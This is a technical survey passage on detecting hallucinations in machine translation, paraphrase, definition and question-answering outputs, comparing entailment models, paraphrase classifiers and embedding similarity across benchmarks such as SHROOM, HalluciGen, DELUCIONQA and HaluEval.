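A translation should carry over everything in the original. Suppose a medicine leaflet reads "Take one tablet at night. Do not drive the next morning", and the translation contains only the first sentence. The source entails the translation, so a one-way test passes it even though the warning is missing. A two-way test flags it because the translation does not entail the source. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier translation metric based on the idea that a perfect translation and its reference entail each other.

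The same holds for tools that reword a sentence, and partly for definitions. "A bird" correctly describes a sparrow but is too broad to define "sparrow". Only the reverse test, which checks whether being a bird implies being a sparrow, catches that.

Testing whether the source and output mean the same is the wrong check for summaries and many answers, because they can correctly leave out parts of the source. For example, if a document gives a clinic's weekday and Saturday hours, a two-way test against the document would flag a correct answer about Saturday because it omits the weekday hours. Comparing the answer with only the relevant sentence reduces the problem, but that sentence will often still contain more than the answer.

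Even for translation and rewording, researchers disagree about whether the output must also entail the source. Gogoulou and colleagues require only that the source entail the output. If the source is "it is cold and wet", they count "it is cold and windy" as a hallucination but "it is cold" as merely an imperfect paraphrase. A thesis summarised by IIIT Hyderabad requires equivalence for translations and paraphrases, and one-way entailment for definitions. Under this report's definition of hallucination, flagging a pure omission is a false positive, even when the omission is an error that a translator would want to fix.

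### Training on questions and on scrambled sentences

Paraphrase classifiers learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled as having the same meaning or not. QQP (Quora Question Pairs), one of two datasets that appear repeatedly in work on hallucination, contains pairs of questions from the forum Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024) suspected in *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6* that a model trained on QQP might do worse on statements because the dataset contains only questions.

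PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) addresses a different weakness, which is that a classifier can do well on most collections of sentence pairs by measuring word overlap. In those collections, pairs that mean the same also share more words. The pairs in PAWS share most of their words whether or not they mean the same. To take an invented example, "The gallery lent the painting to the museum" and "The museum lent the painting to the gallery" contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that relied on overlap would wrongly call them paraphrases.

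Hallucinated text often reuses the source's words but changes their meaning. The false sentence about Malcolm Fraser's home, which all five NLI models tested by Falke and colleagues got wrong, took nearly every word from its source. Training on PAWS should make a detector more sensitive to who did what to whom. It is less clear that this training helps with invented details, since rearranging a sentence adds no new details to it.

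### The SHROOM competition

The main test of these methods on short outputs is SHROOM, a competition that Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) describe in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*. They collected 4,000 English outputs from models: 1,500 translations, 1,000 paraphrases and 1,500 dictionary definitions of a word seen in a sentence. For each output, five crowd workers answered the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?", and the majority answer became the label. The question is one-way, so an output that left something out could still count as faithful.

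For paraphrases, the reference could be the sentence that the model had reworded. For translations and definitions, it was the correct answer, such as an existing English translation. Having a correct answer makes the test easier to run but less like real use, where nobody has a correct translation to compare with. It can also mislead a detector, as in an example where the French source is "Est-ce que tu l'aimes?", the reference is "Do you love him?" and the output is "Do you love her?" The French allows both, and the annotators accepted the output, but a detector that compares only the two English sentences could reasonably flag it.

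Mickus and colleagues released 1,000 labelled outputs for development and kept 3,000 for the test, split evenly between two tracks. On the model-aware track, but not the model-agnostic one, teams knew which model had produced each output and could examine that model. The extra access seems to have helped little, since few teams used it and the best scores were lower on the model-aware track.

Forty-two teams took part. The organisers' baseline prompted Mistral-7B, an open language model, to answer whether the reference supported the output. It was right on 69.7% of model-agnostic items and 74.5% of model-aware ones. The best entries reached accuracies of 84.7% and 81.3%. A detector that accepted every output would have scored 59.3% and 63.3%.

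The sample of outputs was artificial. For the model-aware paraphrases, Mickus and colleagues generated 50 candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the least word overlap. For the other track, they adjusted the model's length setting to provoke hallucinations. Many translations came from languages with little training data, and some were badly wrong. For example, one translated a sentence about moving goods by ship as a statement about a gas-fired device.

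### What the NLI and paraphrase entries did

Several teams built on NLI models. Maksimov (2024), in *DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, reports that a combination of pretrained NLI models outperformed more complicated ones. Borra, Savelli and colleagues (2024), in *MALTO at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, took a vote among three models pretrained on NLI. Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, further trained a multilingual NLI model on the 1,000 development items. They flagged outputs with an entailment score below 0.8, the threshold that was most accurate on 80 trial items.

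In *HalluSafe at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Rahimi, Amirzadeh and colleagues (2024) trained an NLI model on SNLI but left out the neutral examples, as Kryściński and colleagues had done in 2019. They then labelled 3,000 SHROOM outputs by hand and continued training on those. In *Maha Bhaashya at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Bhamidipati, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used no SHROOM training data.

Other teams used models trained on paraphrases. Rykov and colleagues started from the Mutual Implication Score, a model designed to judge paraphrases. It runs the two texts through an NLI-trained network in both orders and combines the results into a single score. The model was originally trained on QQP, and they added 108,463 pairs from PAWS. They chose thresholds on the development data, separately for each track and task. Obiso, Tu and Pustejovsky (2024), in *HaRMoNEE at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, fine-tuned Vectara's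 detector, which 9 of the 33 teams with known methods used. They list its training data as SNLI, MNLI and PAWS, so it is part entailment model and part paraphrase model. They used a threshold of 0.5.

Some entries that used NLI did poorly. *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (2024) combined NLI with embedding similarity and large language models, and *Maria at SemEval 2024 Task 6* (2024) used it alongside cosine similarity.

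| Team | Method | Model-agnostic accuracy (%) | Model-aware accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry on each track | | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepPavlov | Several pretrained NLI models | 82.1 | 79.9 |
| SmurfCat | Two-way model, QQP and PAWS | 81 | 78 |
| MALTO | Vote of three NLI-based models | 80.1 | – |
| HaRMoNEE | Vectara's detector, fine-tuned | 78.5 | 81.3 |
| HalluSafe | NLI, then 3,000 hand-labelled outputs | 75.9 | 78.3 |
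| AILS-NTUA | NLI, fine-tuned | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Maha Bhaashya | NLI, no SHROOM training | 74.9 | 60.6 |
| HalluSafe | NLI, no SHROOM training | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| Baseline | Prompted Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| SLPL SHROOM | Similarity, NLI and language models | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| Pass everything | | 59.3 | 63.3 |
| MARiA | NLI and cosine similarity | 49.8 | 50.5 |

The NLI entries in the table range from chance level to 82.1% on the model-agnostic track, so much depends on how a team implements the method. MARiA's scores barely correlated with the annotators' votes, so no change of threshold would have fixed it. Maha Bhaashya lost 14 points between two tracks with a similar mix of labels. One difference is that the model-aware paraphrases came without a target text. A system that expected one would have compared a quarter of the outputs with nothing, though it is unclear whether that happened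 here.

Further training on SHROOM data helped modestly. HalluSafe gained about four points. Vectara's detector scored 79.4% on the model-aware track before any fine-tuning, which would have placed it around eleventh. It won with 81.3% after four passes over the track's 501 development items, but three passes (80.5%) or five (80.3%) would have left it behind the runner-up's 80.6%. Teams could submit up to 50 sets of predictions, and those that submitted more tended to rank higher. Small gaps near the top of the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

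The benefit of PAWS is similarly uncertain. Rykov and colleagues give the original Mutual Implication Score 80% and 77% on the two tracks in one table but 77% and 80% in another. The average is 78.5% in both tables, and adding PAWS raised it to 79.5%. Scoring each pair in only one direction lowered the average by two points, which is a little surprising because the annotators had answered a one-way question. Few of the outputs may have been pure omissions, in which case scoring the second direction would do little harm and would provide a second estimate for the same pair.

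Accuracy also depended on the task. These are model-aware results:

| | Paraphrases | Translations | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaRMoNEE, Vectara's detector fine-tuned | 87.5% | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| AILS-NTUA, NLI model fine-tuned | 80.3% | 78.9% | 70.3% |

Definitions were hardest for both. Obiso and colleagues note that a reference definition can contain much more or much less than the output. The reference for "avid" lists several meanings, including "keen" and "eager", while the output was "Having an intense interest in something." Four of the five annotators accepted it. A detector that checks whether the two texts mean the same might well have flagged it for covering only part of the reference.

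### When the annotators disagree

In one SHROOM item, the task is to define "J" in a sentence about stepping outside to smoke one. The reference is "A marijuana cigarette" and the output is "A cigarette." Three annotators called the output a hallucination and two did not. The reference entails the output if "cigarette" covers anything rolled in paper and smoked, but the output is wrong if "cigarette" means tobacco. Mickus and colleagues accept that speakers can reasonably differ on this. The output would fail a two-way entailment test on either reading, because "a cigarette" does not entail "a marijuana cigarette".

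The annotators split three to two on about 30% of the items. Carelessness is probably not the main reason. When Mickus and colleagues reviewed 200 judgements, half of them from the five fastest workers, they could find a sensible reason for every one. They acknowledge that more annotators per item might have produced clearer majorities.

These split items limit how much the accuracies can show. A detector that was right on every other item and guessed on the split ones would score

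0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 50% = 85%,

almost exactly the winning score. Mickus and colleagues conclude that the top results are consistent with guessing on the hard items. But the total does not show that the winners did guess. A detector that was right on 90% of the clear items and 72% of the split ones would score 84.6%. To separate the two cases, one needs accuracy on each group of items.

Grigoriadou and colleagues plotted the errors of a three-model vote that included their NLI model. The errors peaked at items where 60% of the annotators had seen a hallucination, so split items did cause many of the errors. But a detector that guessed would also make many errors on items where only 40% had seen one, so the one-sided peak suggests that the vote tended to pass doubtful outputs.

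A score of 85% may also be closer to the maximum than it looks. If 60% of all readers would call an item a hallucination, a random panel of five would reach that majority only 68% of the time, so a detector that always matched the majority of all readers would still disagree with the label on about a third of such items. If every item that split the panel were like this and all readers agreed on the rest, the highest expected accuracy would be about 90%. The real maximum depends on how readers in general would divide, which five votes per item cannot establish.

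Some majority labels are also doubtful. Rahimi and colleagues list an item in which the reference defines "pigstick" as a staff that carries a flag above a sailboat's mast, and the output is "A halyard", which is a rope. The item is labeled "Not Hallucination", so their detector was marked wrong for flagging it. In other cases the detector was plainly at fault. For example, it passed "A number between five and eight" as a rewording of "A five, six, seven, eight". Word overlap could explain this error, which pairs like those in PAWS are meant to prevent.

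Because annotators disagreed, Mickus and colleagues also measured how closely each detector's scores tracked the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. The best rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Developers may find a detector's score more useful than a verdict on the cigarette example, because they can send outputs with middling scores to a person for review.

### Choosing the hallucinated one of two

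HalluciGen, a 2024 competition, avoided much of this ambiguity by giving detectors a source sentence and two outputs, exactly one of them hallucinated, and asking which it was (Dürlich, Gogoulou and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 Eloquent Lab*). The test contains 119 paraphrase items in English, 119 in Swedish, and 100 translation items in each direction for English-French and English-German.

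Annotators first checked a machine-written paraphrase of each sentence. If it was faithful, they wrote a hallucinated counterpart, for instance by changing a name, number, tense or pronoun, or by adding something. Most of the translation errors came from an existing collection of deliberately flawed translations. The three paraphrase annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for English and 0.88 for Swedish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their detailed guidelines may partly explain why they agreed so much more often than SHROOM's crowd workers.

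As a baseline, Dürlich and colleagues used a multilingual NLI model with two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". It scored each output against the source and picked the one with less support as the hallucination. This needs no threshold, because the detector only compares the two outputs, even when both look well supported or both look bad. For translations, the model compared the source sentence directly with the output in the other language, so unlike most SHROOM entries it did not use a reference translation.

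Gogoulou and colleagues later tested open language models from the Llama 3, Mixtral, EuroLLM and GPT-SW3 families on the same items, using six prompts and no fine-tuning. The table compares the F1 scores of the NLI model, the best open model, and the best entry in the 2024 competition. The best competition entry was a version of GPT-4 in every row.

| Test | NLI model | Best open model, average over prompts | Best open model, best prompt | Best 2024 entry |
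|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Swedish paraphrase | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| English to French | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| French to English | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| English to German | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| German to English | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The NLI model did about as well as the open models overall. It was ahead of them on Swedish paraphrases and on translation from French, and behind on the other three translation tests. On English paraphrases the comparison depends on the prompt, because Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored from 0.69 to 0.94 with different wordings. The most successful prompt asked which output "supports" the source, without mentioning hallucination. An NLI model takes no prompt, so it avoids this problem. It also always gives a usable answer, whereas Mixtral models sometimes replied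 that both outputs were hallucinated, or that neither was.

With about 100 items per test, a gap of three or four points could easily be chance. Comparing languages is even harder because the tests contain different mixes of errors. Additions make up 42 of the 119 Swedish hallucinations but only 11 of the English ones. The English-to-French test contains only additions and changed dates, names and numbers, while the French-to-English test also has negations, tenses and antonyms. The NLI model's scores of 0.73 on English to German and 0.88 on French to English may therefore reflect the mix of errors as much as the languages. All the language models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the near tie may not hold for newer ones.

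### Why a single output is harder to judge

A detector that can choose between two outputs may still fail when it sees only one. Suppose it gives these support scores to the outputs for two sources:

| | Faithful output | Hallucinated output |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Source B | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In a forced choice between the two outputs for each source, the detector is right both times, because the hallucinated output scores lower. But no single threshold separates all four outputs. A threshold high enough to catch the hallucination for source A (above 0.70) also flags the faithful output for source B (0.60). The AUROC is 0.75, because one of the four pairs of a faithful and a hallucinated output is in the wrong order (0.60 against 0.70).

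Scores can shift like this for reasons unrelated to hallucination, such as a long source, unusual vocabulary in the source, or a faithful output that rewords it very freely. In a forced choice, both outputs share the same source, so much of the shift cancels out, and exactly one of the two is known to be hallucinated. In ordinary use, the detector has to classify a single output, most outputs may be faithful, and whether 0.65 is a low score depends on the particular source.

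The forced-choice results are more relevant to systems that draft several candidates and keep one, as in the re-ranking experiments of Falke and colleagues. But if every candidate is hallucinated, the highest-scoring one will still be wrong.

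## Sentence embeddings: is the output close to the source?

Embedding detectors use a bi-encoder, so they compare the source and output only as vectors. The developer cuts the source into passages, embeds each passage and the output, and keeps the highest cosine similarity. Writing e(x) for the embedding of a text x, the support score of an output o is

support(o) = maxₖ cos(e(o), e(sₖ)),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the source passages. The maximum serves the same purpose as in SummaC, since one matching passage is enough.

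The method needs labelled hallucinations only to choose the threshold. With a multilingual embedding model, it can also compare a German sentence directly with its English translation. But the score measures closeness in meaning, and a hallucinated output can be very close to its source.

### Why a wrong detail barely moves the vector

Because Sentence-BERT averages over a whole sentence, a single changed word has limited influence. A simplified calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose every distinct word has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and a sentence's embedding is the average of its word vectors. The notice about the Alder Street library has 15 words. The output with "$5 million" in place of "$2 million" shares 14 of them, so

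cos = 14 / √(15 × 15) = 0.93.

The same calculation for the other outputs gives:

| Output | Faithful? | Cosine with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number ("$5 million") | No | 0.93 |
| Added detail ("built in 1931") | No | 0.91 |
| Reworded | Yes | 0.69 |
| Shortened | Yes | 0.68 |
| A sentence with no words in common | No | 0 |

Both on-topic hallucinations score higher than both faithful outputs. A threshold of 0.5 would catch only the unrelated sentence, and a threshold of 0.8 would flag the two faithful outputs but miss the wrong price and the invented date.

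Real embedding models handle rewording much better than this, because training gives "reopened" and "opened again" similar vectors. But training also tends to give "$2 million" and "$5 million", or the names of two cities, similar vectors, because they occur in similar sentences. Changing one word also shifts the vectors of the words around it through attention, so the exact effect varies between models.

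The training task also affects which errors an embedding model can detect. LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model used in several of the studies below, was trained to rank candidate translations of a sentence. If most of the wrong candidates are about something else, the model can find the right one without being sensitive to a change in a single digit.

Negation causes the same difficulty. In the annotation guidelines for SHROOM, Mickus and colleagues give "You're a scam artist" as a reference and "You're not a good scam artist" as a clear hallucination. The output keeps every word of the reference and adds two. The guidelines also include a faithful output, "I can't do it alone", whose reference also contains the sentence "You have to help me." The hallucination scores 0.82 in the simplified calculation, and the faithful output scores 0.71.

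### Answers from a car manual

In *DELUCIONQA*, Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested a cosine detector on answers about the 2023 Jeep Gladiator. They wrote or selected 913 questions, retrieved passages from the car's manual, and had ChatGPT answer from those passages. Crowd workers labelled each answer sentence as supported by the passages, in conflict with them, or neither. Any answer with at least one unsupported sentence counted as hallucinated, and 738 of the 2,038 answers had one.

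The detector applies the same rule. It embeds every sentence of the answer and of the retrieved text with a small Sentence-BERT model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. An answer sentence passes if its cosine similarity with at least one retrieved sentence is above 0.6. If any answer sentence fails, the detector flags the whole answer. Sadat and colleagues chose 0.6 by trying thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 216 development answers.

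On the 671 test answers, the cosine detector had an F1 of 0.64 for hallucinated answers. Flagging every answer would have given 0.55. Sadat and colleagues mainly report macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful answers. They give 69.45 out of 100 for the cosine detector, although the two class scores they print (63.84 and 73.55) average 68.7.

A simple word-matching rule did slightly better, with a macro F1 of 71.09. It finds phrases that an answer sentence shares with a source sentence, ignores very short ones, and divides the length of the shared phrases by the length of the shorter sentence. Sadat and colleagues attribute its advantage to answers that merge several source sentences or use only part of one. When a short answer sentence repeats part of a long source sentence, the rest of the source sentence may lower their cosine similarity. The rule avoids this by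 dividing by the shorter length.

They also tried a hybrid, in which an answer sentence passes if either measure accepts it. Its macro F1 was 70.81, no better than word matching alone, and the hybrid and word matching had identical scores on the development answers. The paper lists the hybrid's thresholds as 0.1 for cosine and 0.9 for word overlap, but these are probably swapped, because a cosine threshold of 0.1 would accept almost every sentence. If so, the tuned hybrid accepted a sentence on cosine alone only if it was nearly identical to a source sentence, and the embeddings contributed almost nothing.

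A similarity test can miss a wrong figure in an answer that is on topic. When asked how far away the key fob works, ChatGPT answered "up to several hundred feet" when the retrieved text was insufficient. With better retrieval, it gave the correct range of 66 feet. A passage about locking the doors with the key fob would be close in meaning to either answer.

### Translations detached from their source

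Embeddings do much better when a hallucination is entirely unrelated to the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, give the example of a sentence about a marvellous view from a window that was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". They compared each German source with its English translation, so they needed no human reference translation.

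Dale and colleagues compared two embedding models, LaBSE and LASER, with an NLI model whose entailment probabilities in the two directions were multiplied. The baseline was the probability that the translation system assigned to its own output. They tested these methods on 3,415 translations that ten earlier methods had picked out as suspicious from 1.8 million. Professional annotators had labelled 323 of them as hallucinations, meaning severe errors detached from the source, and 1,044 as containing lesser errors. Some of the hallucinations were "fully detached", meaning that the source supported none of their content.

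| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, all | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Two-way NLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| Translation system's own probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4% | 20.8% |

LaBSE separated fully detached translations from the rest almost perfectly. It was also the only detector that clearly ordered full hallucinations, partial ones and other translations by severity. Dale and colleagues attribute the gap between the two embedding models to their training, since training LaBSE to rank translations teaches it more directly to order them by quality.

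Even so, at a LaBSE threshold that catches 90% of all the hallucinations, about three in four of the flagged translations are not hallucinations. With 323 hallucinations among 3,415 translations, that implies a false positive rate of about 27%. Some of the 3,415 may have been unusually hard to judge, since other methods had already marked them as suspicious.

The definition of hallucination used for translation also favours embeddings. A wrong name counts as a lesser error, so a detector is not penalised for missing it. Dale and colleagues found that LaBSE and LASER both failed to flag most of the lesser errors. Under the broader definition used for summaries, some of those errors would be hallucinations, and the embedding models would have missed them.

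*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up covering 18 translation directions, found that LaBSE still worked well between English and widely used languages such as Spanish and Russian. Most external detectors, including LaBSE, did much worse on Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, probably because they were trained on too little text in those languages. The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, which is built on multilingual sentence embeddings called SONAR and trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning. It matched the best detectors on the widely used languages and outperformed them on the other three.

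Large language models have since become strong competitors. Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) report in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters beat the previous best detector on widely used languages by up to 0.16 in Matthews correlation. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The advantage was smaller for languages with little training data.

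Researchers still use embeddings to look for detached translations. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares SONAR embeddings of each output and its reference translation. To choose a cosine threshold for hallucination, the researchers shuffled the references and measured how similar each one was to an unrelated sentence. This is a sensible way to detect outputs about the wrong thing, but it doesn't show how translations with one wrong fact would score, because shuffling produces no such pairs.

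### Embedding entries in SHROOM

Most hallucinations in the SHROOM competition are closer to the reference than a fully detached translation is to its source. The embedding detectors, like the other entries, mostly compared each output with its reference.

*SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* offers the most direct comparison between sentence embeddings and NLI, testing both on the same outputs. It uses LaBSE embeddings with an untuned cosine threshold of 0.5, and an NLI model built on DeBERTa.

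| Detector | Model-agnostic accuracy (%) | Model-aware accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SLPL SHROOM, NLI model | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| DUTh, T5 similarity with trained classifiers | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| DUTh, LaBSE similarity with trained classifiers | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| SLPL SHROOM, LaBSE with threshold 0.5 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| AlphaIntellect, neural network on Sentence-BERT vectors | 65.4 | 71.1 |
| Bolaca, classifiers on Sentence-BERT vectors | 61.3 | 62.6 |
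| Baseline, prompted Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| Pass everything | 59.3 | 63.3 |

The NLI model was ahead of LaBSE by 12 points on one track and 7 on the other. The untuned threshold accounts for part of the gap, but the NLI model also did better on a measure that does not depend on a threshold, the rank correlation between its scores and the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. This correlation was 0.69 and 0.66 on the two tracks, compared with 0.46 and 0.43 for LaBSE.

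The comparison also explains why the team placed low. Its official accuracy matches LaBSE's on the model-aware track (70.6%) and that of Zephyr-7B, a prompted language model, on the other track. The team's own NLI model would have placed higher on both.

Iordanidou, Maslaris and Arampatzis (2024), in *DUTh at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, show how much the threshold matters. They used three embedding models to measure the similarity between each output and its reference. They then clustered unlabelled outputs into two groups and used the groups as labels to train several standard classifiers. On the model-agnostic track, the classifiers received only the similarity scores, so they could only learn where to divide them. LaBSE reached 73.7% on this track, eight points more than with the fixed threshold of 0.5. Differences in text preparation may account for some of the gain.

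Feeding the embeddings into a classifier worked less well. Rösener, Vandici and Wei (2024), in *Team Bolaca at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, did this with Sentence-BERT and scored about the same as a detector that accepts every output. A team from IRIT and Berger-Levrault, whose paper's title is about how sensitive sentence embeddings are to hallucinations, reached 78.3% and 78.1%. If its entry relied mainly on embeddings, then embeddings can match a decent NLI model on short outputs, though both remain several points behind the winners.

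### *The Semantic Illusion*

The strongest claim against embedding detectors comes from Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, who concludes that they cannot detect the plausible errors of modern language models. Sinha's detector averages three scores:

- the highest cosine between the output and any source document
- the entailment probability of the least supported output sentence, from an NLI model called BART-large-MNLI
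- the share of the output's content words that have a similar word in the source

Sinha set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses labelled hallucinations to find a value that catches a chosen share of them. Sinha aimed to catch 95%.

| Dataset | Hallucinated outputs | Hallucinations caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
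| HaluEval | Wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Errors in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The detector separated the swapped answers perfectly. This fits the translation results, because an answer to a different question rarely matches the source. On HaluEval, however, it flagged every faithful answer as hallucinated.

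In the abstract, Sinha attributes these rates to "embedding-based methods", but all four come from the average of three scores. Sinha tested the scores separately only on HaluEval, so the RAGTruth and WikiBio results do not show how well cosine similarity would do alone.

#### Are the HaluEval errors real?

Sinha describes the errors in HaluEval as real hallucinations, in contrast to artificial ones made by swapping answers. HaluEval's question-answering errors are real in the sense that a language model wrote them, but ChatGPT was instructed to write plausible wrong answers and was not trying to answer correctly. Each error is also paired with a correct answer to the same question, unlike mistakes made in ordinary use.

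The 0% and 100% figures therefore come from two kinds of constructed error, one very easy to detect and one designed to be hard. They are weak evidence of how often a detector would fail on the errors that a language model makes unprompted. RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors come from language models doing ordinary tasks.

Mickus and colleagues also object that HaluEval's annotation does not necessarily focus on the input given to the model, and that its annotators search the internet for facts. Labels made that way may measure whether a claim is true rather than whether the source supports it. The objection probably matters less for the paired answers, which don't depend on annotators' searches.

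#### Comparing methods at the same recall

Sinha also tested other detectors on HaluEval. Balanced accuracy is calculated here from the other two columns.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings | 94.3% | 100% | 47% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% | 47% |
| BGE reranker (cross-encoder) | 94.9% | 99% | 48% |
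| BART-large-MNLI alone | 94.2% | 100% | 47% |
| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% | 68% |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 7% | 80% |

The reranker fails even though it processes both texts together. It was trained to score whether a passage is relevant to a search query, and a wrong answer can be just as relevant as a right one. Processing the texts together does not help much if the model was trained to score relevance instead of whether the source supports the output.

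GPT-4o-mini had a far lower false positive rate than the other detectors, but it missed a third of the hallucinations, while they missed about one in twenty. A detector that misses more hallucinations can usually flag fewer faithful answers. To account for this, Sinha estimated the three-score detector's false positive rate if it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. The rate would still be about 78%, so GPT-4o-mini keeps a large advantage at equal recall.

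The 78% is also worse than guessing, because flagging 67% of all answers at random would catch 67% of the hallucinations and flag only 67% of the faithful answers. The detector does worse than guessing at other thresholds too. When it caught 80.6% of the hallucinations, it flagged 90.2% of the faithful answers.

Sinha did not report the NLI pair's false positive rate at 67% recall, but the figures in the table give an upper limit. Discarding 28% of the pair's flags at random would lower recall from 93.2% to 67% and the false positive rate from 57% to 41%. A better threshold would probably reduce the false positive rate further. GPT-4o-mini is still clearly the best, but the two NLI models are also well ahead of the three-score detector.

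#### Score direction and sample size

Some of the detector's failure comes from a small number of unusual answers. Sinha's scores measure risk, so subtracting them from 1 turns them into support scores:

| Dataset | Mean support, faithful | Mean support, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.890 | 0.507 |
| HaluEval | 0.698 | 0.668 |
| WikiBio | 0.934 | 0.838 |

The detector caught about 95% of HaluEval's hallucinations only by flagging every answer with a support score of 0.94 or less, a threshold far above the average score for faithful answers. The remaining 5% or so scored higher than any faithful answer in the test. Length may be one reason, since a long wrong answer that repeats much of the passage can be closer to it than a short correct one.

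On both HaluEval and WikiBio, hallucinated outputs have lower support on average, as they should, and the gap is larger on WikiBio. Sinha nevertheless describes the direction of the scores as "reversed" on WikiBio compared with HaluEval, and uses this supposed reversal to distinguish GPT-3's crude inventions from ChatGPT's plausible errors and to argue that embeddings become less useful as language models improve. A check of 30 examples from each dataset found different kinds of error, but the datasets also differ in how their errors arose, since GPT-3 wrote the biographies without a source and ChatGPT wrote its wrong answers on request. On RAGTruth, the false positive rates were similar for outputs from OpenAI's models (89%), Llama 2 (86%) and Mistral (88%).

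The samples are small as well. The RAGTruth rate was measured on 65 faithful outputs, and its 95% confidence interval is 77% to 94.5%. Splitting those outputs by model or task leaves too few in each group to compare closely. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio biographies contain hallucinations, so only about 19 are faithful. With so few, a measured rate of 50% could come from a true rate of 30% or 70%. The interval for the two NLI models on HaluEval is 46% to 68%, and the one for GPT-4o-mini is 3% to 14%.

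#### Embeddings and NLI are different cases

Sinha treats cosine similarity and entailment as two measures of the same thing and concludes that neither is sufficient. The evidence against embeddings is much stronger than the evidence against entailment. Two embedding models, one of them large and commercial, failed completely on HaluEval, as one would expect from a score that measures closeness in meaning.

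The NLI result depended on the model. BART-large-MNLI alone flagged every faithful answer, but combining it with a DeBERTa model cut the false positive rate to 57% with nearly the same recall. Sinha's detector also gave the NLI model each source document as a single premise, an approach that had worked badly for the MNLI-trained model Laban and colleagues tested. The 100% false positive rate therefore shows only that one NLI model, used in one way, failed on one set of deliberately plausible errors. The 57% rate is still too high for most uses, but it doesn't show that entailment and similarity fail for the same reason.

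### An AUROC below chance

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, report an even worse result for cosine similarity. They had Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, answer questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD v2, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. On 5,000 test answers, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.411 and word overlap had 0.422, both worse than chance (0.5).

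Salehmohamed and colleagues do not specify which texts the test compares, but the source was probably not one of them. Elsewhere in the paper, they compute cosine similarity between the model's answer and the dataset's correct answers. If the test did the same, it measures whether an answer resembles the expected one and provides little evidence about detectors that compare an output with its source passage.

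Unanswerable questions could explain why the result is below chance. They have no correct answer in the dataset, so when the model rightly declines to answer, its reply has nothing to match. If such replies received low similarity scores, faithful outputs would fall to the bottom of the ranking. The AUROC calculation may instead have used the scores in the wrong direction, which would make the true value for cosine 0.589, only slightly better than guessing. The labels add further uncertainty because another language model, Mistral-7B, produced them, not people.

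## Small models trained to judge support

Most of the models described so far originally had another purpose, such as labelling sentence pairs, spotting duplicate questions or matching translations. The alternative is to train a small model on the task itself, using pairs of a source and an output labelled "supported" or "unsupported". Such pairs are scarce. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect labels from crowd workers in 2019, but the workers agreed too little for the labels to be reliable, and researchers need most of the existing hand-labelled datasets for testing. Training examples therefore have to come from elsewhere, and their origin affects which errors the model learns to detect.

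### Sentences corrupted by rule

FactCC, the detector that Kryściński and colleagues trained, learned from news sentences that a program had altered. The program picks a sentence from an article and keeps it as a supported example. It adds a second supported example by back-translation, which means translating the sentence into another language (French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian) and back into English, so that the wording changes. It then makes unsupported examples in four ways:

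- replacing a name with another name from the article
- replacing a number or date with another from the article
- replacing a pronoun, such as "his" with "your"
- adding or removing a negation

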